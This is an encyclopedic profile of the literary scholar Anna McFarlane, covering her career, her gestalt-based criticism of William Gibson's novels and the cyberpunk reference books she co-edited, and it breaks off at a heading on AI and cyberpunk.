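# Anna McFarlane: scholar of cyberpunk, William Gibson and the medical humanities

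## Who is Anna McFarlane and what posts has she held?

Anna McFarlane is a literary scholar who works on science fiction, fantasy and medicine. She is the James Murray Beattie Lecturer in Fantasy Literature at the University of Glasgow, according to her 2026 author page at Luna Press Publishing. She wrote her doctoral thesis and first book on the novelist William Gibson, and co-edited two reference books on cyberpunk with Graham J. Murphy and Lars Schmeink. Since the mid-2010s, most of her paid research has been on science fiction and medicine, particularly pregnancy and reproduction.

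### The subjects she works on

Cyberpunk is a kind of science fiction that developed in the 1980s. Its writers were interested in computer networks, altered bodies and corporate power, and their heroes tend to be hackers and petty criminals at the bottom of a rich, high-tech city. The word later spread to a style in film, games and fashion. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Warwick, Mark Fisher (1999) treated Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner*, David Cronenberg's film *Videodrome* and William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* as key cyberpunk works, and argued that the breakdown of the boundary between the animate and the inanimate is central to all three. *Videodrome* is about a television signal and has no hackers, so critics were already using the label quite loosely.

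William Gibson, born in 1948, is the American-Canadian writer most often associated with cyberpunk. By 2018 he had written eleven novels, one of them with Bruce Sterling, about two dozen short stories and the screenplay for the Hollywood film *Johnny Mnemonic*, according to Frelik's *Introducing William Gibson. Or Not* (2018). *Neuromancer* (1984) follows a washed-up hacker whom a mysterious employer hires for one more break-in. It and its sequels, *Count Zero* and *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, form the Sprawl trilogy. People who wanted to define and promote cyberpunk in the 1980s held these books up as the model, according to *An analysis of selected "cyberpunk" works by William Gibson* (2005), a University of Cape Town thesis. Gibson later moved his settings towards the present day, which is a large part of his appeal to McFarlane. In *A gestalt approach to the science fiction novels of William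 Gibson* (2015), she writes that the early novels represent 1980s cyberpunk, while the later ones test how far a book can go into the contemporary world and still count as science fiction.

Posthumanism questions the human being as the measure of mind and agency, and considers machines, networks and other entities alongside humans. Donna Haraway's essay "A Cyborg Manifesto" is one of its founding texts. Haraway proposed the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as a figure for feminist politics because it crosses the usual line between people and their tools. N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), was warier and objected to the idea that a mind is a pattern of information that could leave its body behind. *Neuromancer* has material for both positions, since the hired fighter Molly has blades under her fingernails and the hacker hero despises his own body as "meat". An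 entry on Gibson at the website Critical Posthumanism (2015) connects Molly with Haraway's cyborg and credits Gibson with a continuing influence on the field.

The medical humanities are the study of health, illness and medicine through literature, history, philosophy and the arts. In a 2018 interview, The Medicine Maker's *Does Sci-fi Predict Future Tech?*, Gavin Miller, the Glasgow scholar who led the first medical project McFarlane worked on, described three ways scholars in the field can engage with medicine. They can complement it, for instance by using literature as "bibliotherapy" for people in mental distress. They can put it in context, as a historian does by showing how calmly the Victorians regarded sportsmen who took coca. They can also criticise it, and Miller's example was the argument over medicalisation, the treatment of more and more of life as a medical matter, particularly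 in psychiatry. McFarlane's work on pregnancy mostly takes this third, critical approach.

### Doctorate and first editorial work

McFarlane received her PhD from the University of St Andrews on 23 June 2015. In her thesis, which Sarah Dillon supervised, she read Gibson's novels using gestalt psychology, the theory that the mind organises what it perceives into wholes. She used the same method in her first monograph, *Cyberpunk Culture and Psychology* (Routledge, 2021).

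In the spring of 2015, before she received her doctorate, McFarlane became co-editor of Vector (2015), the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association. Glyn Morgan, who had joined a year earlier as features editor, invited her. The post was unpaid, since volunteers run the association, but it put her in touch with fans and reviewers as well as academics. Her first editorial, for issue 279, introduced a review of the previous year's books, television, audio and comics. She singled out Gibson's *The Peripheral* (2014) as a novel that combined his cyberpunk style with his newer interest in contemporary settings, and she hoped that future issues would take up one of its concerns, the blurring boundary between present and future. Vector's *New editors incoming* (2017) announced in August of that year that she and Morgan were leaving. McFarlane stayed on for issue 285, and Polina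 Levontin and Jo Lindsay Walton took over from issue 286 in early 2018.

Her first edited book, *Adam Roberts: Critical Essays* (2016), also comes from this period. She and Christos Callow Jr. edited the collection, about a British novelist who is also a historian and critic of science fiction, for the small press Gylphi. Their introduction, *New model writer* (Callow and McFarlane, 2016), presents Roberts as an author who blurs the distinction some people would like to keep between science fiction and mainstream literature.

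In her own chapter, McFarlane compared Roberts's *Jack Glass* (2012), an interstellar crime story, with Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy. Asimov's galactic history moves in cycles, with one empire falling so that another can rise. She argued that Roberts instead shows "history and time taking place in a quantum and chaotic paradigm", and she saw political meaning in this change in how science fiction writers imagine history. The chapter is closely related to her doctoral thesis, in which she had used chaos theory to read Gibson's novels of the 1990s.

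Dougherty (2017) reviewed the collection at length and warmly in *Science Fiction Studies*. The review, *Adam Roberts, Reader's Writer*, called it "a serious, playful, and very handsome volume" and dealt mostly with the odder contributions. Paul Graham Raven's chapter is a story about a vanished work of criticism, in which Raven falls out with the book's editors because he will not hand the text over. Paul March-Russell closes the volume with another reading of *Jack Glass*, and asks whether anyone can reliably identify science fiction as a genre. Dougherty gave McFarlane's chapter only a few sentences and did not object to its argument, so his review is better evidence of the book's reception than of the reception of her reading. McFarlane has remained interested in Roberts, and in December 2024 she discussed his novel *The This* on *A Meal of Thorns*, the podcast of the *Ancillary Review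 of Books*.

### Research posts at Glasgow

McFarlane's move into medicine began with a grant to Gavin Miller at Glasgow. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, awarded it in 2015 for *Science fiction and the medical humanities* (Wellcome, 2015), a project on why science fiction matters to humanities scholars who study medicine. The later call for chapters for *The Edinburgh Companion to Science Fiction and the Medical Humanities* (2020) dates the project to 2015–2017. McFarlane reported on its launch in 2016 in the *SFRA Review*, the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, according to Gubacsi (2020) in *Medical Humanities and the Fantastic*.

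A researcher on a project of this kind carries out a plan that the grant holder has already agreed with the funder. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research Assistant* advertisement, the assistant would run the project's blog and social media, build an online database of sources, organise workshops and conferences, help Miller edit a themed journal issue, and administer a creative-writing competition and the book of its winning entries. The university offered the post for one year initially, at seven hours a week. Assuming a 35-hour full-time week, the advertised salary scale works out at roughly £5,400 to £6,100 a year pro rata.

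McFarlane very probably held this post, though the advertisement does not include a name. Around 2016, Gizmodo Australia described her as one of the academics working under Miller and published her appeal for readers to add novels, stories, films and television programmes to the database, which then had six films in it. She also edited *A Practical Guide to the Resurrected* (2017), an anthology of 21 stories about science fiction and medicine, which fits the paperback Miller had promised Wellcome.

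During the same project, McFarlane won a £1,534 grant of her own from the Wellcome Trust for *Nursing, Reproduction, and Writing* (2016), which ran from March to June that year. She proposed to study how the Scottish writer Naomi Mitchison (1897–1999) drew on her experiences as a geneticist and a nurse in her science fiction and her campaigning for women's reproductive rights. McFarlane promised a conference paper and a journal article. She published the article, *'Becoming Acquainted With All That Pain'* (McFarlane, 2019), in *Literature and Medicine* three years later, presenting her reading of nursing as activism. Reproduction has been her main subject ever since the grant.

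McFarlane's next post was a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship at Glasgow. *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2017* (2017) lists her project as "Products of Conception: Pregnancy and Science Fiction, 1968-2015". The British Academy is the United Kingdom's national body for the humanities and social sciences, and its postdoctoral fellows are early-career scholars who carry out research they have designed themselves, normally over three years. McFarlane had been an assistant on Miller's project, which covered medicine in general. As a fellow, she could focus on pregnancy and read beyond fiction. In August 2018, McFarlane (2018), in *Sharing experiences of pregnancy and trauma through science fiction*, described a study that included women's memoirs, medical advice and online resources as well as novels and films.

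Her publications did not closely match the posts she held at the time. She had already taken up pregnancy as a research subject when the first of the cyberpunk reference books (2020) and the Gibson monograph (2021) came out, so the publication dates do not reflect the order of her interests.

### Leeds, Glasgow again, and Lancaster

McFarlane then became Lecturer in Medical Humanities at the University of Leeds, the first time her job title included the medical humanities. A British lecturer teaches, does research and helps with administration, and the rank is roughly equivalent to assistant professor in the United States.

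The dates of her Leeds post are approximate. Her Leeds profile on the news site The Conversation lists her as still co-editing the *Edinburgh Companion*, so the profile dates from between the call for chapters in 2020 and the book's publication in 2025. Her 2023 article on Paul McAuley's novel *Austral*, in *Reproductive Loss in the Anthropocene*, is in the online repository that Leeds shares with Sheffield and York, which is a weak sign that she had arrived by then. She was also employed by Leeds when Lancaster University gave her a visiting award, which she took up in May 2024.

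The University of Glasgow (2024) advertised the James Murray Beattie Lectureship on 8 April 2024, with a closing date of 6 May, as a full-time, open-ended post at £39,347 to £44,263 a year. The university would consider experts in any area of fantasy literature but was particularly interested in gender and sexuality, and in English-language writing from around the world. McFarlane was speaking publicly as a Glasgow academic by July 2025, when she gave an online talk on science fiction and the medical humanities.

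The lectureship brought her back to the University of Glasgow, where fantasy had become an established subject. Since 2015 the university has taught what it describes as the world's first master's degree in fantasy literature, and in 2020 it founded a Centre for Fantasy and the Fantastic, which runs conferences and supports doctoral students. McFarlane has adapted her existing subject to this setting. She was one of three keynote speakers at the centre's annual conference in May 2025, according to the events page of the university's *School of Critical Studies*. She announced her topic on Bluesky as queer pregnancy in fantastika, a collective name for science fiction, fantasy and horror. Two months earlier she had discussed trust and mistrust in science fiction with Donna Haraway and the novelist Temi Oh at the British Academy.

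Alongside the lectureship, she is a Visiting Collaborator on Lancaster's Future of Human Reproduction project, which is also funded by Wellcome and brings together bioethics, law, speculative design and literary studies. Lancaster University's *Visiting Collaborator Award* notice describes plans for an interactive event, joint seminars and a film screening. In *Science Fiction and the Futures of Human Reproduction*, McFarlane writes that she went on to organise a conference at Lancaster on reproduction and speculative culture. With the curator Tom Dillon, she also led a session for philosophers on the history of ectogenesis, the development of a fetus outside the human body, and asked the participants to write very short science fiction stories.

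Sources disagree about when this role began. McFarlane gives May 2024, but QEPNT's *March 2026* (2026), an online notice of members' publications, dates her work with the project from 2023. Her first-hand account is more reliable, and the earlier year may reflect the award or the first conversations about it. The notice also announced her new article on Louisa Hall's novel *Reproduction*, in a special issue that members of the Lancaster project had edited.

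### The Palgrave series

McFarlane's main editorial role, apart from single books, is with "Palgrave Science Fiction and Fantasy: A New Canon", a series of short introductions to individual works. Sean Guynes writes in *Edited Projects* that he and Keren Omry edited the series from 2020 to 2023, then handed it to McFarlane and Timothy S. Miller. Guynes and Omry had published ten volumes, including ones on Tolkien's *The Hobbit*, Frank Herbert's *Dune* and the video game series *Mass Effect*.

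A series editor helps decide which books get written and who writes them, and sees the manuscripts through to publication. Palgrave asks for fewer than 30,000 words and a similar structure each time, so that teachers can use the books in class. Each book covers the background of the work and its author, its reception, and the main ways critics have approached it. Although the series has "canon" in its title, the publisher says it does not aim to decide which works are canonical. Sustained criticism of these texts is meant to be a way that a new canon might form over time, and McFarlane now helps choose the texts. Timothy S. Miller's own companion to Peter S. Beagle's *The Last Unicorn*, published in 2024, is among the volumes to appear since the handover.

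## How does she read William Gibson's novels?

McFarlane reads Gibson as a writer about perception. She is interested in how his characters turn a mass of impressions into something they can recognise, and in what they miss by doing so. Her thesis and first book use a method she calls "gestalt literary criticism". The book, *Cyberpunk Culture and Psychology* (McFarlane, 2021), follows the novels in order from *Neuromancer* to *Agency*.

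### From gestalt psychology to criticism

*Gestalt* is German for "form" or "shape". Early in the twentieth century, the psychologists Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler argued that people perceive organised wholes from the start, rather than adding up separate bits of colour and sound. A common illustration, which McFarlane also uses, is Rubin's vase, a drawing that looks either like a white vase on a black background or like two black faces in profile on a white one. The drawing stays the same, but the viewer can switch between the two images by taking a different area as the figure and treating the rest as background. Most people cannot see both at once.

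Piotrowska's (2021) master's thesis at the University of York, *Gestalt Psychology in the Modernist Künstlerroman of James Joyce and Virginia Woolf*, lists other rules of this kind. The mind groups things that look alike or lie close together, and it fills in gaps, so a circle with a piece missing still looks like a circle. Piotrowska also notes that Koffka objected to the popular slogan that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. He said the whole is *different* from the sum, which fits the vase better. McFarlane uses the popular version, though little in her argument depends on it.

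Rudolf Arnheim applied gestalt theory to art. He pointed out that the colour people see in one part of a painting depends on the colours next to it, so they cannot judge any part on its own. Wolfgang Iser applied it to reading, notably in *The Act of Reading* (1978). A reader takes in a novel one sentence at a time, builds a consistent picture from what has come so far, and has to revise it when a later passage does not fit.

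Iser's account covers the reading of fiction in general. McFarlane describes her own contribution as using gestalt theory for literary criticism. She also looks at perception inside the novels, examining what the characters can and cannot perceive, how Gibson's imagery works, and where a book makes its readers see the same material differently.

She tries this approach on science fiction because the genre deals with the relationship between self and other, and the self meets the other through perception. A human character never sees inside an artificial intelligence and has to judge it by how it appears. McFarlane also compares opposites such as human and machine to the vase and the faces, because each gives the other its outline. This is a useful corrective for critics who feel obliged to choose a side, though it makes it harder to say when one side does matter more.

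### What counts as alive in the Sprawl trilogy

In *Neuromancer*, an artificial intelligence called Wintermute uses the hacker Case to try to merge with a second AI, Neuromancer. The Tessier-Ashpool family had both AIs designed so that they could not merge, but they do, and in the sequels hackers meet voodoo spirits in cyberspace that are aspects of the merged intelligence. In the first chapter of *Cyberpunk Culture and Psychology*, McFarlane asks in what sense such entities are alive. Gibson calls them "gestalt", so the novels give some support for her choice of method.

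Her reading relies on autopoiesis, or self-making, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in 1973. Earlier definitions of life often picked out one function, such as reproduction, which made it hard to account for a sterile mule. Maturana and Varela instead defined life by its organisation. A cell is a network of chemical processes that make the parts needed to keep the network running. This definition doesn't obviously require flesh. The zaibatsus, the giant corporations in *Neuromancer*, keep producing themselves even as their people change. Case reflects that nobody could kill one by assassinating a dozen executives, because others would step up to replace them.

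McFarlane also traces this biology back to gestalt psychology. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty drew on the gestalt psychologists, and Varela credited European phenomenology, the study of lived experience, as a major influence. The biology also drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, listed seven faculties needed for cognition: perceiving, remembering, inferring, learning, evaluating, communicating and moving. He insisted that they work only together, and that a system lacking any one of them has no cognition. Wintermute fits this list fairly well. It can ring a row of payphones as Case walks past them, and it holds together the shattered mind of the man who gives Case his orders.

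Defining life as a pattern is risky because, if the material does not matter, a mind could presumably leave its body behind, which is the fantasy Hayles objected to. McFarlane responds by adopting Cary Wolfe's version of posthumanism, which rejects both the escape from the body and the idea of a self-sufficient human subject. She argues that perception always takes place from somewhere, so a theory based on perception keeps the subject in a body and in its surroundings. This works well for Case, who has to return to his body, but it is less clear how it would apply to an intelligence spread across the whole network.

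Suoranta (2023), a University of Helsinki scholar who has published on Gibson's later novels, raised a related objection in his review of *Cyberpunk Culture and Psychology* for *Fantastika Journal*. He wrote that an autopoietic system has to produce itself and keep itself distinct from its surroundings, and that McFarlane disregards the second condition. A cell meets it with a membrane it makes and repairs. Suoranta thinks the zaibatsus meet it through branding and elaborate legal arrangements. In his reading, Wintermute and Neuromancer give up autopoiesis altogether, because they merge with each other and then with all of cyberspace, until nobody can tell them apart from it.

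McFarlane describes life as a pattern that stands out against a background of randomness, and she connects this with figure and ground in Rubin's vase. But the vase stands out from the faces only because somebody is looking at it, whereas a cell keeps itself separate from its surroundings by maintaining its membrane, and dies if it stops.

His reading of the two AIs is more doubtful. Before the merger, their owners, the Tessier-Ashpools, had imposed the separation between them. The AIs were not maintaining it, and Wintermute spends the whole novel trying to get rid of it. It is hard to see how they could give up a form of self-distinction that they never had.

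The aftermath is also more complicated than dissolution. The merged intelligence tells Case that it is now the matrix, Gibson's other word for cyberspace, which supports Suoranta. But it also tells him that it has found another of its own kind through signals from the Centauri system, so something must exist outside it. By *Count Zero* it has become several spirits with different characters, so it has new internal divisions too.

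In theoretical biology, *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* (2019) treats an organism's network of processes as reaching beyond its body, and the body as biology's way of keeping the organism distinct. On that view, a living thing can spread out and still be alive, as long as something keeps it distinct. Gibson never explains what keeps the merged AI distinct. Suoranta has therefore found a gap in McFarlane's account, one that makes the trilogy more interesting, but his conclusion that the AIs abandon autopoiesis goes further than the novels do.

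### Chaos in the Bridge trilogy

McFarlane reads Gibson's novels of the 1990s through chaos theory. A chaotic system, such as the weather, follows fixed rules, but tiny differences at the start grow so quickly that nobody can forecast it for long. Such systems still produce recognisable patterns, and scientists came to see randomness as a possible source of complex order. The Bridge trilogy takes its name from a settlement with this kind of order, a town that squatters have built without a plan on the damaged bridge between San Francisco and Oakland.

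McFarlane uses chaos as a metaphor for tensions between opposites in these books, particularly between physical space and cyberspace. The clearest example is Rei Toei, the *idoru* or virtual pop star of the second novel. She begins as software that appears as a hologram, and by the end of the trilogy she has become an independent consciousness with a physical form. Because chaos is a metaphor here, the mathematics of chaos does not make McFarlane's reading more or less true.

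In the trilogy, humans still have an advantage over artificial intelligences. The unsigned entry on Gibson at Critical Posthumanism points out that his characters can grasp chaotic systems by intuition, which the artificial intelligences cannot do. The entry calls this human exceptionalism, the belief that people have a special quality that sets them above everything else. Gibson became much less confident in this intuition in his next novel.

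### Gift and trap: *Pattern Recognition*

*Pattern Recognition* (2003) was Gibson's first novel set in the present, or more exactly the very recent past. A reviewer in the Austin Chronicle asked whether he was burned out on the future. The critic Veronica Hollinger was more sympathetic. She called the new style "science fiction realism" and suggested that technology and politics were changing too fast for the old kind of extrapolation.

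Cayce Pollard, the heroine of *Pattern Recognition*, is a market researcher who can spot trends early. Her father, Win, who had worked in intelligence, disappeared in New York on 11 September 2001. He used to warn her about apophenia, which the novel defines as "the spontaneous perception of connections and meaningfulness in unrelated things" (quoted in The Independent). McFarlane sees this kind of faulty pattern recognition as a key theme of Gibson's fiction after the attacks, and argues that gestalt perception both enables and limits knowledge.

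The plot shows how this works. Somebody is releasing short, beautiful film clips online, without titles or explanation, and Cayce belongs to a forum of people obsessed with them. No single clip means much, so the fans have to put them together, and they disagree about how. Some believe the clips come from a finished film, while others think the maker is still working on it. Both groups have the same material, as two people looking at Rubin's vase do, and each new clip looks different depending on which whole the viewer already has in mind.

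Without this habit of assembling wholes, no one would know anything about the film. The clips would be unconnected videos, and Cayce would have no reason to look for the person behind them. She would also have no career, since she makes her living by recognising patterns she cannot explain.

The same habit also misleads people. Cayce's mother believes she can hear Win's voice in recordings of static. She is filling the gap left by her missing husband, just as a viewer fills the gap in the broken circle. Cayce has the opposite difficulty. After somebody breaks into the flat where she is staying and odd coincidences pile up, she cannot tell whether she is being paranoid, even though some of the people she suspects really are following her.

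Win's warning is hard to follow because a true pattern and a false one can feel the same to the person who sees them. Cayce makes progress only when she can check her impressions against something. Another fan finds a number hidden in one of the clips, and a retired cryptographer trades her an e-mail address for an antique calculator. The address leads her to a brain-injured woman in Moscow who has been editing the film with her sister's help. Cayce has no comparable way to check her impressions about Win, and the novel does not fully explain what happened to him.

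The attacks show the other limit of pattern recognition. People recognise what resembles something they already know, so they can easily miss an event without a close precedent and over-explain it afterwards. The Independent's reviewer argued more bluntly that Gibson presents too much reliance on pattern recognition as bogus knowledge, and applied this to politicians who wanted to search everyone's data for terrorists. McFarlane's reading is closer to the novel, in which Gibson calls pattern recognition "both a gift and a trap". Cayce cannot give it up to become more careful, because she has no other way of perceiving.

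Gibson joked about this while promoting the book. In Salon's *Nodal point* (2003), the interviewer asked why Cayce's name sounds exactly like Case, the hero of *Neuromancer*, and whether Gibson had come full circle. "You're experiencing apophenia," Gibson replied. The joke was slightly unfair, since he had chosen both names.

### Divided selves and double views

*Spook Country* (2007) and *Zero History* (2010) complete what critics call the Blue Ant or Bigend trilogy, after an advertising agency and its owner. McFarlane reads *Spook Country* through psychoanalysis and argues that the gestalt in the novel creates a fragmented subject. A gestalt is a whole, and the best-known explanation of how a whole can have this effect is Jacques Lacan's account of the mirror stage. A baby who can barely control its limbs sees a complete, coordinated body in the mirror and identifies with it. From then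 on, its idea of itself is an image from outside that its actual experience never quite matches, and this mismatch makes the person feel fragmented.

Gibson's novel has plenty of material for such a reading. One of its subjects is locative art, in which artists attach virtual images to real places so that only people wearing a headset can see them. Gibson also divides the story between three main characters, who each know only part of what is going on.

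In McFarlane's reading of *Zero History*, the gestalt becomes a parallax view. Parallax is the apparent movement of an object when the observer changes position. In *The Parallax View*, Zizek (2006) made it a philosophical term for a gap between two viewpoints that nobody can reconcile. McFarlane uses it for a view that oscillates between the world readers know and the world in the text. For example, the novel features a T-shirt so ugly that surveillance cameras are programmed to forget whoever wears it. The reader alternates between seeing the shirt as plausible security technology and as pure science fiction.

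Jaak Tomberg had described the effect differently. According to the summary in *Agents or Pawns*, he thinks these novels read as realism and science fiction at the same time, even within a single sentence, which he calls "double vision". Suoranta says that McFarlane skilfully develops Tomberg's findings, but seeing two things at once is different from alternating between them, as people do with Rubin's vase. If Tomberg is right, the vase is a poor analogy for Gibson's sentences. Readers probably vary, and neither critic's account is based on a test of what readers experience.

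### From sight to touch

The thesis had five chapters and stopped at *Zero History*. The book keeps the same five subjects in the same order and adds chapters on *The Peripheral* (2014) and *Agency* (2020). These additions changed the argument. The thesis ended with parallax, a visual effect, and McFarlane concluded it by stressing Gibson's engagement with visual culture. In the book, she traces his career from sight to touch.

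*The Peripheral* gave her good reason for this. Lemov (2015) explains in *On Not Being There* that the novel has two futures. The first is ten to fifteen years away, and the second comes seventy years later, after a collapse of the climate and much else that only a fifth of humanity has survived. Flynne Fisher lives in the nearer future and works remotely in the later one through a "peripheral", an artificial body that lets her see, move and feel there. Her brother is a former soldier whose unit wore *haptics*, touch-based devices that the army used to direct the men's bodies from a distance.

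McFarlane connects the visual emphasis in Gibson's earlier work with a tendency to place humans above other entities, and touch with what she regards as a fully posthuman view, in which people are part of a network with their environment. A person can observe something from across a room without being affected by it, but can't press on it without feeling it press back. The soldiers show that being part of such a network can be grim. Suoranta, in *The Ironic Transhumanity of William Gibson's The Peripheral*, likewise finds characters struggling against a capitalist system that threatens to absorb them.

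The shift from sight to touch across Gibson's novels is one of emphasis. The Sprawl trilogy already had simstim, an entertainment medium that transmits another person's full range of sensations, and Case uses it to share Molly's body, including her pain. McFarlane also argues in her first chapter that the visual style of those novels reflects their posthuman content, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a visual emphasis favours humans. The two claims are compatible if Gibson's early plots admit non-human minds while his imagery still favours a human observer. The Bridge trilogy, where human pattern-spotters outdo the machines, is better evidence for the shift than *Neuromancer*.

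*Agency* takes place partly in an alternative 2017 in which Donald Trump lost the election, and its central character is an artificial intelligence called Eunice. Suoranta singles out McFarlane's discussion of race and artificial intelligence in the novel, and of whether readers should take its ending, which is remarkably happy for a Gibson novel, entirely seriously. He also says she deals carefully with the novel's shortcomings and was one of the first critics to write about it at length.

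### How the book was received

Suoranta judged the book very favourably overall, calling it "a stellar accomplishment", mainly because of how it divides its attention among the novels. Critics tend to focus on *Neuromancer*, but McFarlane covers the six novels of the first two trilogies in two chapters and gives each of the five later novels its own chapter. Several other books on Gibson had appeared since 2010, but few scholars had examined the entire Blue Ant trilogy in depth.

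Suoranta was less happy with the title. *Cyberpunk Culture and Psychology* includes neither "Gibson" nor "gestalt", though the book is mainly about both, and he guessed that the publisher had influenced the choice. All seven chapters are about Gibson, which supports his complaint. The subtitle, *Seeing through the Mirrorshades*, refers to the mirrored sunglasses that became a cyberpunk emblem, an odd choice for an argument that ends with touch. Suoranta also wanted one more chapter to connect the argument properly with cyberpunk at large. He would have preferred a more recent theoretical basis, such as Hayles's later work on cognition, but admitted that this was his own bias.

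His review appears to be the only full one of the book, and McFarlane does not seem to have replied to it in print. Routledge's page for the book has two endorsements. Hollinger, whose work on Gibson deals with some of the same questions, calls it "one of the most insightful and convincing readings" of Gibson's fiction, and Lars Schmeink praises McFarlane as an innovative scholar. These endorsements are weaker evidence than a review that also finds fault, because publishers print them to sell books and Schmeink is her co-editor.

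Some evidence suggests that the method can be applied beyond Gibson's novels. Piotrowska, who cites McFarlane's thesis, applied gestalt literary criticism to two modernist novels about artists, Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* and Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. She argued that both novels frustrate the mind's wish for complete forms by leaving their artists' development unfinished. She could name only one other recent example of gestalt criticism, Cleo Hanaway-Oakley's 2017 book on Joyce and film.

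## What has she written about cyberpunk culture and artificial intelligence?

The two reference books that McFarlane edited with Graham J. Murphy and Lars Schmeink cover cyberpunk beyond Gibson, in film, games, music, fashion and philosophy. The first came out in 2020, the same year as her chapter on artificial intelligence. In both, she treats cyberpunk more as a description of present-day life than as a set of stories about the future.

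### The *Companion* and its argument

McFarlane edited *The Routledge Companion to Cyberpunk Culture* (2020) with Murphy and Schmeink. The three share the credit, so it isn't safe to attribute the book's general argument to her alone. Murphy, a Canadian critic, had already tried to widen the subject in *Beyond Cyberpunk* (2010), a collection he edited with Sherryl Vint that covers information technology and global capitalism as well as fiction. He later wrote about a 24-issue comic-book adaptation of Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* for *Cyberpunk and Visual Culture*, which he edited with Schmeink, a German scholar who has also written on genetic engineering in science fiction.

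The collection argues that cyberpunk has become "a cultural formation", which Pitts identifies as the book's distinctive idea in *Review of The Routledge Companion to Cyberpunk Culture*. A genre is a category of works with shared conventions, while a cultural formation is looser and broader, and includes the images, habits and ideas that people use to make sense of their world. Someone can take part in it by playing a game or dressing in a certain way, without reading a Gibson novel.

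The editors point to the influence of *Blade Runner* on cinema and photography, to the word "cyberspace", which Gibson introduced in a short story, and to the green digital rain of *The Matrix*. They also make the bolder claim that cyberpunk "remains alive and relevant because it is our quotidian reality". Cyberpunk's influence doesn't establish that daily life resembles it, though, because a film can shape how later films look without resembling anybody's daily life. Daily life can also come to resemble a novel that few people have read.

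The *Companion* has 49 chapters besides its introduction. In *Beyond Cyberpunk Culture*, Andrews counts 29 of them in the first part, "Cultural Texts", which covers literature and film, then television, comics and games. Nine are short case studies, each paired with a more general chapter. For example, an essay on feminist cyberpunk comes before one on Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners*. For the case studies, the editors mostly chose less familiar works over *Neuromancer* and *Blade Runner*.

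Two of the contributors disagree about whether video games can be cyberpunk. In the chapter on video games, Paweł Frelik insists that there is no such thing as a cyberpunk video game, because games are distinguished by what the player does, not by their theme or look. Christian Knöppler follows him with a case study of the *Deus Ex* series, which he calls cyberpunk. If cyberpunk is a genre, one of them must be wrong, but the editors' broader definition allows for both views. That breadth makes the definition useful for organising a book but also hard to disprove.

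The 14 chapters of the second part, "Cultural Theory", connect cyberpunk with feminism, queer theory, ecology and other fields. In this part, Murphy and Isiah Lavender III write about Afrofuturism, the science fiction and art of Africa and its diaspora. The editors' claim that cyberpunk is "everywhere" depends heavily on the third part, "Cultural Locales", since a style confined to North America and Britain would hardly fit that description. Its six chapters cover places including Latin America, Cuba, India and Germany. In the chapter on Japan, Brian Ruh explains that Western cyberpunk quickly became popular there, and that people soon applied the label to Japanese authors who were not consciously writing in that style. Such authors can be part of a cultural formation even if they do not belong to a literary school.

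### Is there a cyberpunk culture?

Pitts accepted the editors' framework. He thought earlier scholarship had focused too much on novels and films, and he valued the *Companion* for presenting cyberpunk as a global response to late capitalism. He recommended it for undergraduate courses and scholars new to the field, but found it "somewhat limited" for specialists who already know the history and theory. The hardcover he reviewed cost $225.40, so most undergraduates would have needed a library copy or the much cheaper e-book.

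Andrews found every chapter worthwhile but rejected the idea that unites them. He thought the chapters show that cyberpunk merged with film noir, feminism, animation, Indigenous studies and much else until it split into many separate kinds of work. He cited Gibson's own recent novels *The Peripheral* and *Agency*, which are about ecological collapse and in which he saw very little punk and no cyberspace.

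He also compared cyberpunk with space opera, the interstellar adventure tradition that runs from E. E. Smith to *Star Wars*. Space opera has influenced several media, and Elon Musk named a drone ship after a spacecraft in one of Iain M. Banks's novels, yet Andrews thought it would be tenuous to talk of a "space opera culture". The comparison is effective because the editors mostly offer evidence of cyberpunk's influence. To answer it, they would need to explain what makes a popular style a culture and which styles don't qualify.

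Some of his other points are weaker. He suggested that nothing could be less punk than lasting for decades, and cited Murphy's chapter, which calls the 1986 anthology *Mirrorshades* a possible tombstone for the movement. But Murphy was writing about a small group of authors, and a group can break up while other people keep using its ideas. Andrews proposed "technoculture" or "cyberculture" as a better heading. Either would fit all 49 chapters, but "technoculture" would also fit almost any book about technology and society. The word "cyberpunk" at least keeps attention on people with little power inside systems they don't own.

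Danielle Shalet reviewed the *Companion* in the journal *Foundation*. Schmeink called the review mixed when he announced it on his website, but the passage he quoted is entirely favourable. In it, Shalet praises the editors for showing the importance of cyberpunk as a culture through their selection and arrangement of the essays, and adds that "nothing is done in this book by accident". Andrews drew the opposite conclusion from the same table of contents. An author's selection from a mixed review is a poor guide to the whole, so Shalet's praise counts for less than the assessments by Pitts and Andrews.

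### Fifty people who made it

*Fifty Key Figures in Cyberpunk Culture* (McFarlane, Murphy and Schmeink, 2022) is a student guide that covers the same history through essays on individuals from the 1970s to the present. It starts before cyberpunk had a name, since Bruce Bethke's story "Cyberpunk" appeared in 1983.

The publisher's description names sixteen of the entries, and only three of those are about writers with stories in *Mirrorshades*: Cadigan, Gibson and Bruce Sterling. Others are about people who worked in different media, including Katsuhiro Ōtomo, who created *Akira*, the game designer Mike Pondsmith, the musician Janelle Monáe and the Wachowskis, who directed *The Matrix*. Four more are about the theorists Jean Baudrillard, Rosi Braidotti, Donna Haraway and Sadie Plant.

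Including theorists implies that people who interpreted cyberpunk also helped to make it. This is reasonable for Haraway, whose cyborg has affected how a generation of readers understands characters like Molly in *Neuromancer*. The selection also gives women a much larger place than the 1980s movement did. The sixteen names include Cadigan, who was the only woman in *Mirrorshades*, along with Haraway, Braidotti, Plant and the novelist Nalo Hopkinson.

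This is somewhat circular, because the editors chose the fifty figures themselves, and the variety of their choices cannot independently prove that cyberpunk is as varied as they believe. A list of individuals is also an awkward way to present a cultural formation, which by definition no individual creates. The editors partly addressed this by adding an afterword, "Honorable Mentions", where they could include groups.

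### "AI and Cyberpunk Networks"

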